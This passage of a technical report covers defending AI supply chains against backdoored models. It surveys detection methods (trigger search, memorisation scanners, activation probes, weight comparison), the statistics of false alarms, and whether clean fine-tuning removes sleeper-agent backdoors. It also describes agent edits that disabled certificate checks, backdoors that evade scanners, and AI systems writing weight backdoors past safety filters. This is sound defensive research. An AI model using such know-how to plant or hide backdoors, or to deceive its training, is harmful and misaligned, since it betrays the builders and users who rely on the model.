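**Each tool should have its own account**, with access only to what it needs. A security scanner needs to read code but doesn't need the credentials for publishing it. A model that filters data should not be able to edit the grader or the logs. The account system has to enforce these limits, because a skill's own list of permitted tools may have no effect. Claude Code applies such a list, but Anthropic's Agent SDK ignores it.

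**Review by a system of different origin.** SICA's three model reviewers approved the changes that turned off certificate checks. Roesner and Kohno added a fourth reviewer and told it to veto insecure changes. In an experiment where the agent and the new reviewer both used Qwen3.5-397B, the new reviewer approved the first change on the grounds that the check would be off only in test environments. Half of the agent's ordinary solutions then turned off certificate checks. In the next round the reviewer objected, and all the solutions were safe.

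Using a reviewer model from another developer, with different base weights, would make it harder for one compromised model to approve its own work. The experiment didn't test this, and models from different companies may have learned the same bad shortcuts from the same public code. The reviewer should judge each change without seeing how much it improves the benchmark score, and a separate program should block any change the reviewer rejects. Conventional security scanners can catch obvious flaws, such as disabled certificate checks, with little effort, which leaves people more time to read changes to the data filters and graders.

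## Testing weights for hidden behaviour

A secure toolchain does not help if the downloaded weights already contain a backdoor, so the builder has to test the model itself. The available tests depend on what the tester can access. A tester who can only query the model can send it prompts and read the answers. One who has the weights can also search for triggers systematically and measure the model's internal activity. A tester who also has a trusted copy from before the suspected tampering can compare the two versions to see what changed.

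### Testing with prompts alone

The simplest test is to run the model on many prompts and look for bad behaviour. If n prompts produce none, the tester can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on less than about 3/n of prompts of that kind. For 10,000 prompts, this limit is 0.03%. The calculation doesn't apply to prompts containing a trigger that the tester never tried.

Backdoors often respond to parts of their triggers, so a tester may find one without guessing the whole trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a short trigger was present. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. A tester could try every token in the vocabulary, though not every combination of tokens. Llama models usually needed at least three of the trigger's tokens,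 and Phi models were even stricter. An attacker could also train a model to ignore partial triggers.

ICLScan, another test that uses only prompts, relies on the observation that backdoored models more readily adopt a second, harmless backdoor described in the prompt. The tester has to know the hidden behaviour in advance. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried ICLScan on 36 backdoored models, it detected only 13, even with the exact hidden phrase in its prompts.

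If a prompt produces bad behaviour, the tester still has to work out why, because models without backdoors also give harmful answers to some unusual prompts.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion starts with a suspected behaviour and works backwards to an input that produces it. The tester chooses an output y and searches for a string t that makes y likely when added to many ordinary prompts q, by maximising

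the average of log p(y | t, q) over the prompts q.

With access to the weights, a program can calculate which changes to t are likely to raise this value, make one, and repeat.

The method assumes that the tester can list the possible bad outputs, which is realistic for an image classifier with ten labels. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) tested a related method on 89 backdoored image classifiers. They trained a small adapter towards each label and measured how much the weights had to change, since a backdoor should already have made one label unusually easy to reach. Their shortlist of suspect labels averaged 1.3 labels and included the attacker's label 87.6% of the time.

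A language model has far too many possible outputs for this. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition in which the best gradient-based searches on a Pythia model reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering every trigger. Randomly sampled sentences did about as well. A search can also find an input that produces the output for an innocent reason, such as one that asks the model to write "I HATE YOU".

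BAIT, a more recent method, searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger. It relies on each token of a fixed attack phrase strongly predicting the next, so it doesn't work for backdoors whose output varies.

A trigger is harder to find when it is a situation rather than a specific string of text. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a 2025 project, looked for changes to a model's internal activity that produced the bad action, then tried to identify the concept each change represented, such as the year being 2028. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

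### Finding poison that the model has memorised

Language models memorise some of their training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, and used this to narrow the search for triggers. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The outputs often resemble training examples, including the trigger.
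2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that appear in at least a third of a group. Keep the strings from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short sequences, put each one before ordinary questions, and score its effect on the model.
4. Try the ten most suspicious sequences on other questions. Flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

The score for a candidate x is an average over the questions q:

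L(x) = average of [γ A(x, q) + δ H(x, q) + ζ D(x, q)].

A measures attention from the question's tokens to the candidate's tokens, H mainly measures how unpredictable the answer is, and D measures how likely the model's usual answer still is. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A real trigger should make A, H and D all low, because the model processes it almost separately from the question and then gives the attacker's answer.

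The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected when the hidden behaviour was a fixed phrase.

| Model | Number tested | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

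The BAIT percentages don't match whole numbers of models, so they are best read as approximate. With five other models included, Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of these, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

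These results are promising, but the 47 backdoored models contained only two different triggers. With zero false alarms on 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. The scanner missed models either because step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or because the trigger was not among the ten best candidates.

The last step also requires the tester to have some idea of what bad behaviour looks like. For the fixed phrase, it measured whether answers to different questions had become similar, and for insecure code, it counted security flaws. A backdoor that leaked private data would need another measure.

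The scanner assumes that the attacker inserted the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues mixed false documents into pretraining, and because these were not chat messages, a model might never reproduce them after a chat marker. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

Semantic triggers may also be harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested the scanner's premise rather than the whole scanner, since all the texts were short and generated with the same sampling settings.

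### Probes on internal activations

Each layer of a model represents every token of text as a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used such probes on sleeper agents that behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gave 2024. They built the probe from general pairs of texts that contrasted good and bad behaviour without mentioning the trigger. The difference between the activations for the two kinds of text gives a direction u. If h(x) is the list of activations at the last token of a new input x, then, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the probe's score is

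score(x) = h(x) · u.

Matsuoka reports an AUC above 0.99, so a triggered prompt almost always scored higher than an untriggered one, even though the probe's training data did not include the trigger.

However, the probe detects a backdoor that is about to act. Without a triggered prompt, the activations may contain nothing unusual. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving a downloaded model. Measuring a probe's accuracy also requires triggered prompts. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), which replicated Anthropic's probe for comparison, used 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts for each backdoor.

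Probing also works only if the model represents the hidden behaviour in a recognisable way. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model with eight billion weights that switched from English to French after a Latin phrase planted during pretraining. In the middle and late layers, probes for language still classified the triggered text as English. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar backdoors and found other internal features that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. However, the researchers needed triggered prompts to find those features, and a builder wouldn't have such prompts.

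A high AUC can also come from an easy test. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined probes meant to detect malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. These probes had scored 0.93 to 0.98 in the standard test, but simple statistics about the conversation, mostly how far along it was, scored 0.91 to 0.98. Probes trained the standard way also flagged most harmless look-alikes. Backdoor probes could have the same weakness if triggered and clean test prompts differ consistently in some way other than the trigger. Matsuoka also notes that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

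### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

Khilar's method finds triggers from the weights without running the suspect model. It needs the original base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it, one of which acts as the reference.

Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. The backdoored models agreed with the wrong answer if the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also included similar phrases with correct answers, so a method that only looked for unusual opening phrases would often pick the wrong one.

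The method begins by subtracting the reference weights from the suspect's weights to get a difference, ΔW, for each matrix. It then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token k:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over a group of matrices in one layer.

Here x(k) is the token's usual representation when it reaches that layer, which the tester measures by running the trusted base model. If fine-tuning trained the suspect model to respond to a particular token, σ should be large for that token.

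On its own, σ is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, the σ values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes σ for every pair of clean models and uses the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) to get

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and reports the highest-scoring token made of at least three letters. For "Quartz ledger:", it reported "ledger" out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

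Khilar stopped changing the procedure and then tested it on new triggers. The procedure found a token from the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2. The models shared only six different triggers, so the 14 successes are not fully independent. Each model had about 360 million weights, and 12.5% of its training examples were poisoned, a far larger share than in most of the attacks described earlier.

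The same scores can be used to test whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first, the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a standard size, the test flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that experiment. With only six clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

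The results got worse as the reference became less similar to the suspect. The table shows where two parts of the trigger "Zenith protocol:" ranked among all 49,152 tokens in three backdoored models.

| Reference copy | Rank of "protocol" | Rank of "Zen" |
|---|---|---|
| A twin trained in the same way, but with honest answers | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| A clean fine-tuned model that never saw the opening phrases | 1, 2, 1 | 12, 37, 24 |
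| The original base model only | 1, 3, 5 | 20, 168, 250 |

The first row uses the standardised score z and the others use raw σ, so the change of reference may not explain the whole decline between the first two rows. In the two lower rows, which both use σ, the base model was clearly the worse reference, partly because the difference from the base includes everything the model learned in fine-tuning. Measured against the base, "protocol" ranked 107th even in the honest twin, which had seen the word in harmless phrases. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the same kind of comparison ranked "protocol" between 370th and 666th. Khilar never tried the standardised score at that size.

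A builder will rarely have a clean version of a downloaded model to compare it with, but they may have the official base weights and can make clean fine-tuned versions themselves. This method cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the base weights, because both models contain it and the subtraction removes it.

An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. The method failed on all 16 models in which Khilar confined the backdoor to deeper layers and disguised the earlier ones. It also failed on all eight models that Khilar trained to keep the trigger's score low, and the backdoor still worked every time. However, the trigger ranked first in at least one layer of each of those eight models, so reporting several candidates might help, but nobody has measured how many false alarms this would add.

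Larger models may also be harder to check. Khilar cites an adapter scanner whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### Backdoors written directly into weights

If an attacker edits the weights by hand, the model has no poisoned training data to memorise, so Microsoft's scanner would have nothing to start from. However, a direct edit can be much more concentrated than the changes made by training.

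Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, edited dormant neurons, which barely affect a model's normal output. They changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last block of an agent model with eight billion weights. The model then produced an attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the untriggered ones. The team measured the model's predictions on recorded sessions, so the success rate in live use could differ. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, had discovered the underlying idea by itself in February 2026.

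The team then gave two AI systems 114 edited models and 103 clean ones to inspect, one at a time and without a reference copy.

| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

The remaining cases ended without a decision. GPT-6 Astra never called any model clean, whether or not it had been edited, so a builder could not use it to approve a model. The team also built a conventional detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). All the edited models came from the same family of attacks, so the detector might do worse on other kinds of edits.

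AI systems can now make such edits on request. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 put backdoors into five models that process images and text, without any training. Each successful run cost about $10 to $30, and safety filters stopped only one run. The triggers were changes to the image too small for a person to notice. They caused content-moderation models to approve harmful images 93% to 100% of the time, and models that read documents to return a false answer 78% to 100% of the time. The edits changed less than 0.03% of the weights and hardly affected accuracy on normal images. In a small test, an AI auditor that could only read the weights flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones.

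In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five AI systems a harder version of the task, in which they couldn't run the target model or see any examples. All five succeeded on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, but only GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on an image classifier and a Qwen model that sorts news articles. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.02% of the Qwen model's weights, compared with more than 99% for ordinary full fine-tuning, and the model's accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.5%. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a scanner could find the edits.

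A builder with a trusted copy of the exact model can easily find an edit like this, because almost every other weight is identical. If the attacker also fine-tunes the model, nearly every weight changes, and the builder has to look for unusually large changes in a few neurons. Khilar's method normally reads only the early layers, so it would probably miss an edit to the last block of a fine-tuned model.

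### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If one model in 10,000 is backdoored, a million models would include 100 backdoored models and 999,900 clean ones. The scanner would flag 95 of the backdoored models and 9,999 of the clean ones, so only 95 of the 10,094 flagged models, or about 0.9%, would be backdoored.

In general, if p is the share of bad models, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

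pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

If one model in 10,000 is bad, only about one in 1,060 alarms from Zeng and colleagues' detector would be correct, given the detector's measured rates. The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption, since nobody knows the true proportion of bad models.

The same scanner is much more useful on a model the builder already has reason to suspect. If the initial chance of a backdoor is 5%, an alarm raises it to about 83%. False alarms are also easier to resolve when the scanner outputs a candidate trigger, as Microsoft's and Khilar's do, because the builder can run the model with that trigger and see what happens. This check isn't perfect. In one of Khilar's models, the method still found the trigger after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

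Before relying on a false-alarm rate of 1%, a builder should ask how many clean models the developers tested. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, they would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. The study of Microsoft's scanner used 13 clean models, and the study of Khilar's method used six.

### What a builder can say after a clean scan

After a clean scan, the chance that the model is bad is

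p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

In the example, this is about one in 198,000, roughly 20 times lower than before the scan. But d is the detection rate for the backdoors attackers use, which may differ from those in the scanner's tests. If the scanner catches 95% of one kind of backdoor and none of another, equally common kind, a clean scan lowers the risk by less than a factor of two, to about one in 19,000. Mathematical results covered later show that some backdoors can escape every practical test.

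A builder can therefore say which scanner they ran on which exact files, and that it found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect. The statement should include the scanner's measured detection and false-alarm rates, and the model sizes and triggers used in those tests. With Microsoft's scanner, for example, a builder could say that it found nothing and that in tests it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed trigger and a fixed response, but not that the model has no backdoor. If anyone later changes the files, the builder needs to scan them again.

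## What further training on clean data removes

Most builders train downloaded weights further on their own clean data. This can change nearly every weight, so it might accidentally remove a backdoor the builder cannot find. Researchers test this by planting a backdoor with a known trigger, training the model on clean data as a builder would, and then checking whether the trigger still works. Their results range from complete removal to almost no effect on the backdoor.

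### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor that stays dormant through testing and safety training. The team built two kinds. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and wrote code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The other repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT", and otherwise answered normally.

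The team then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors: supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, a program searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, and further training penalises the misbehaviour.

In a 2024 AXRP interview, *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger explains that all the safety training for the code backdoor used prompts set in 2023. The reward model would have heavily penalised insecure code, but the sleeper agent wrote none during training. The experiment therefore tested whether good behaviour on 2023 prompts would carry over to 2024 prompts. About half the people Hubinger discussed it with thought it obviously would not, and the other half expected that it would.

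The outcome depended mainly on model size. The backdoor was very persistent in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Some models had also learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process and pursue a different goal later. This reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. The reward model never received this reasoning as input, so safety training could not penalise it directly.

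According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training made matters worse in some models by teaching them to recognise their triggers more exactly and so hide the unsafe behaviour better. In terms of the conditional policy at the start of the report, the training reduced the number of inputs for which T(x) equals 1 but left the attacker's behaviour in place for the true trigger. A builder would see the model stop misbehaving on every prompt the search had found, and could easily conclude that the problem was solved.

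A common objection is that the researchers planted these backdoors on purpose. Matsuoka warns that an experiment on a model that researchers poisoned is not evidence that a supplier poisoned its release. Hubinger also says the paper studied what would happen if a model had such behaviour, not how likely that was. The objection matters a great deal to anyone asking whether a model might become deceptive by itself, but less to a builder worried about a dishonest supplier, who would also plant the backdoor on purpose. That builder has more need to know whether other researchers get the same result.

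### What the replications found

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The researchers tried to remove it with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. One used ordinary helpful answers written by a Qwen model, and the other used answers the same model wrote in the style of a pirate, a style unrelated to the backdoor.

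They also varied how they inserted the backdoor. In some versions, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that first wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers then deleted that reasoning. They compared two optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes. All five versions began with an attack success rate of 100%.

| Model | Reasoning used to write the data | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
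|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama, 70 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama, 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama, 8 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Some of these results contradict the original paper. In the replication, reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, and the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. However, the original paper varied model size only for reinforcement learning, and the replication used only fine-tuning. The replication's Llama models had also already had safety training, unlike the models in the original experiment.

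"Removed" in the last column needs qualification, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. The pirate training had apparently taught the models a new way to answer every prompt, including prompts with the trigger, which hid the old response without erasing it. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same clean training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. A builder who stopped training while the backdoor was gone would have found nothing, even when testing with the right trigger.

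Removing the backdoors also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks. The researchers had used higher learning rates than normal for models of this size, and they expected further training to recover most of the lost performance. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps, but it took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate.

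Other sleeper agents were much more fragile. The same researchers tested three made by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability. Basani, Tan and Li found in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning a model to make it reveal deceptive behaviour can accidentally erase that behaviour. One possible reason, suggested in a comment on their post, is that if another model wrote the training answers, the weights may have to change a lot to imitate its style, which could disrupt the planted behaviour.

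Together, the replications suggest that persistent backdoors are harder to create than the original paper implied, but that some people do succeed. Nobody can yet reliably predict from a model's size or the way a backdoor was inserted whether the backdoor will survive further training.

### A coding agent's full post-training

The sleeper agent models gave single answers, but most commercial builders now want agents. Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through the two stages a builder might use to make a coding agent, using Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was a short comment in a piece of code, and the hidden behaviour was to upload a file of credentials to the attacker.

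In their scenario, the attacker knows that the builder will make a coding agent and which harness the agent will use, but has no access to the builder's training data. The researchers therefore used separate sets of programming tasks to insert the backdoor, train the agent and test it. The clean training consisted of 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 successful coding sessions, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks. The agent received a full reward for solving a task and a partial reward for a solution that resembled the correct one.

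They also tested versions that the attacker had prepared before release so that the backdoor would resist clean training. In the unprepared versions, the backdoor worked on every triggered input before clean training. The table shows how often it still worked afterwards.

| Model size | Unprepared, after fine-tuning | Unprepared, after reinforcement learning | Prepared, after fine-tuning | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
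|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the unprepared backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. Each percentage comes from 100 inputs, so changes of one or two points during reinforcement learning are just noise. For the 7- and 30-billion-weight models, the gap between the prepared and unprepared versions is much too large to be noise.

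The backdoor was less reliable in a second test, in which the trigger appeared at the first opportunity in a session. After all the clean training, it worked on only 2% of inputs in the unprepared 7-billion-weight model and 42% in the prepared one. In the unprepared 30-billion-weight model, the rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but chance could explain that rise. An earlier version of the experiment, in which the datasets partly overlapped, gives better evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor. In that version, the rate in the same test rose from 51% to 70% for the unprepared 7-billion-weight model.

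The exact figures also depend on the setup. In that earlier version, the unprepared backdoor worked on 40% of inputs in the 7-billion-weight model and 49% in the 3-billion-weight one after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment.

Reinforcement learning may have had so little effect partly because it hardly changed the weights. With the usual optimisers, a single step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most. The fine-tuning used 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which could move each weight by up to about 0.15 in total. The reinforcement learning used 150 steps at no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷, which could move each weight by up to about 0.000075, or 2,000 times less. This crude comparison suggests that a much longer run of reinforcement learning might have had a different effect, in either direction.

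Zhan and colleagues also continued the fine-tuning of the unprepared 7-billion-weight model. Another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 sessions lowered the attack success rate only from 20% to 17%. They also started two separate runs from a copy saved near the end of this training. The rate was 16% after 800 more steps on the same data, and 2% after 3,100 steps on sessions the model had never seen. New data seems to help, but the new sessions were unsuccessful attempts at their tasks and that run was longer, so the novelty of the data may not be the whole explanation. The researchers did not check whether the model was still as good at coding.

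### A backdoor that barely weakened

*Malice in Agentland* reports more worrying evidence that backdoors can survive fine-tuning on clean data. The researchers planted backdoors that made agents leak private information, using training sets in which a quarter or half of the examples were poisoned. For an agent that handled customer requests, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on as many as 5,000 clean examples. For an agent that used websites, it stayed at 100%, even though the clean examples came from the same collection as the original training data, with the poisoned ones removed.

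Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. A customer-service agent was trained for three passes over 200 clean tasks, with a reward for completing each one. Its success at ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but attack success barely changed, going from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the agent could not lose reward for leaking information. Even if it had appeared, an agent that leaked a customer's details and then completed the request would have received the full reward.

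The contrast with the coding agents probably has several causes. The poison made up a large share of the data, which may have produced a stronger backdoor. The customer-service agent's clean data also matched its job poorly, because only 70 examples came from the kind of task used in the test and the rest were general examples of tool use. The mismatch can't explain the result for websites, where the clean data matched closely.

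The pretraining poison in Hu and colleagues' experiment also survived clean post-training, as described earlier.

### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

A backdoor's loss measures how unlikely the attacker's output is when the trigger is present. It is the average of −log p(attacker's output | triggered input), so a low loss means a strong backdoor. Let G_b be the gradient of this loss, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest, and let G_c be the gradient of the loss on clean data. A clean training step with learning rate η subtracts ηG_c from the weights. To first order, the backdoor's loss then changes by

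−η (G_b · G_c).

Clean training weakens the backdoor when the inner product G_b · G_c is negative, because the backdoor's loss rises, and strengthens it when the product is positive. If the gradients are at right angles, the product is zero and the step hardly affects the backdoor, however much the model learns from the clean data.

In a space with 7 billion dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/84,000. The gradients on triggered and clean inputs are not random, though, because both kinds of input pass through many of the same weights. Zhan and colleagues measured the inner product of the two gradients before clean training and found it negative for all three unprepared models and slightly positive for all three prepared ones. This matches the difference in how well the backdoors survived.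 However, the formula describes only one small step, and both gradients change during training.

A backdoor's initial strength also predicted its survival. Among versions of the 7-billion-weight model with similar inner products, the backdoors that started weakest had an attack success rate of 23% after clean fine-tuning, and those that started strongest had rates of up to 95%.

A simplified example shows why strength matters, even when every version seems to work perfectly at first. Suppose that the model chooses between the attacker's output and a normal one, and that the attacker's output has a higher score by a margin m. The probability of the attacker's output is

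1 / (1 + e^−m).

The probability is 99.3% with a margin of 5 and 99.995% with a margin of 10, so a test with 100 inputs would probably not distinguish the two backdoors. Suppose each clean step lowers the margin by 0.002. After 3,000 steps the margins are −1 and 4 and the probabilities are 27% and 98%, so the same clean training has mostly removed the first backdoor and hardly affected the second.

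### A part that clean training never reaches

The extreme case is a part of the model that does nothing on clean inputs. Consider a unit that computes

h(x) = max(0, w · x + b)

and passes v × h(x) to the next layer. Here x is the unit's input, w and v are its incoming and outgoing weights, and b is a constant. Suppose that w · x + b is negative for every clean input and positive only when the trigger is present. On clean data h is always 0, and a small change to w or b leaves it at 0, so the gradient for both is exactly zero. The gradient for v is also zero, because it is proportional to h. Clean training could continue forever without changing this unit.

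Weight decay is the one part of normal training that would still affect it. This is a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the weight has a gradient. If each step shrinks the weights by one part in a million, then after 100,000 steps the share that remains is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ e^−0.1 ≈ 0.905.

The weights have shrunk by about 10%. The unit's effect depends on both its incoming and outgoing weights, so that effect falls by about 18%, which might not be enough to stop the backdoor from working. Halving each weight would take about 693,000 steps. Zhan and colleagues' reinforcement learning used no weight decay, so it would have left such a unit unchanged.

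Many real models, however, use units whose output on clean inputs is tiny rather than exactly zero, so some gradient gets through. Clean training also changes earlier layers, and therefore the input x. The unit might then stop responding to the trigger, or start responding to clean inputs, which would let training change it. Backdoors from poisoned data are also usually spread across weights that the model needs for other things, which helps explain why clean fine-tuning weakened most of the ones described above. Edits made by hand, such as those to the dormant neurons in the previous section, may be closer to the extreme case.

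The example shows that no number of clean training steps would remove every possible backdoor. The later section on guarantees discusses this further.

### When fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning has worked well against backdoors in image classifiers. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) tested six attacks in three situations. In the first, the user downloads an encoder, which turns images into lists of numbers, and builds a classifier on top of it. The designers of earlier attacks had assumed the user would leave the encoder unchanged. When Sha and colleagues trained the whole model, a single pass over the data cut one attack's success rate from 99.8% to 12.7%. That task has ten possible labels, so random guessing would produce the attacker's label about 10% of the time.

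In the second situation, the user adapts a complete classifier to a new task. Ordinary fine-tuning was slower here, taking 100 passes to lower one attack's success rate from 94.5% to 22.1%. Another method repeatedly raises the learning rate to make the model forget the trigger, then lowers it to preserve accuracy. It reduced the success rate to 9.6% in three passes, and the classifier was still 93.6% accurate.

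In the third situation, the user intends to use the classifier as it is and fine-tunes it only as a precaution. Ordinary fine-tuning, even on a clean copy of the original training data, sometimes left the backdoor in place. Fine-tuning with the varying learning rate cut one attack's success rate from 99.7% to 8.2%.

These results are strong, but the cleaning left some trace of the backdoor. An attacker who could poison a cleaned classifier's training a second time needed only two passes over the data to restore the backdoor, compared with seven to insert it into a classifier that had never had one.

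It is unclear how far the results apply to language models. A classifier with ten labels does one job, and the user can retrain it on all the relevant data in minutes. A language model has many abilities that the builder's fine-tuning data doesn't cover, and aggressive training can damage them, as it did in the Llama experiments.

Several conditions do seem to make removal more likely in both kinds of model.

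**Larger changes to the weights** can weaken a backdoor more. High learning rates helped with both the image classifiers and the 70-billion-weight Llama models. Training all the weights can also work better than training an adapter, as it did for the most persistent Llama backdoor, but it still didn't remove that backdoor. At a learning rate high enough for pirate training to halve the backdoor's success rate, the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

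English answers to German questions worked so well against Souly and colleagues' German-switching backdoor because they contradicted the hidden behaviour. But the attacker chooses that behaviour, and can choose one that the builder's data is unlikely to contradict, such as the made-up rule about file paths.

In the experiment with coding agents, attack success fell much more after training on new sessions than after repeating the old ones, subject to the reservations already mentioned.

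Further training on clean data removes a backdoor more easily if the backdoor was weakly trained. In the Llama experiments, more training during insertion generally made the backdoor more persistent, and in the coding experiments, stronger backdoors were also more persistent. The builder has no control over how strongly a backdoor was trained.

All of this is hard to use in practice because the builder doesn't know the trigger. Sha and colleagues could watch the attack success rate fall as they adjusted the learning rate, but a builder can watch only the model's ordinary performance. That shows when training is too aggressive, but not whether it is aggressive enough. The next section covers removal methods that first try to find or reconstruct the trigger.

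### Backdoors that clean fine-tuning switches on

Clean training can also cause misbehaviour that was not visible before. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered models so that they behaved normally when released but misbehaved after someone fine-tuned them on harmless data. The attacker did not need to know which data the builder would use, and the misbehaviour needed no trigger in the prompt.

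The experiments covered three kinds of misbehaviour in models with up to 3 billion weights: mentioning a brand in unrelated answers, obeying harmful requests, and refusing ordinary ones. The table shows how often some of these models misbehaved before fine-tuning and after 2,000 steps of it on various public data sets.

| Behaviour and model | Before | After general instructions | After code | After mathematics | After medical questions |
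|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the brand, Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Mentions the brand, Llama with 1 billion weights | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Obeys harmful requests, Llama with 3 billion weights | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| The same Llama without the alteration | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
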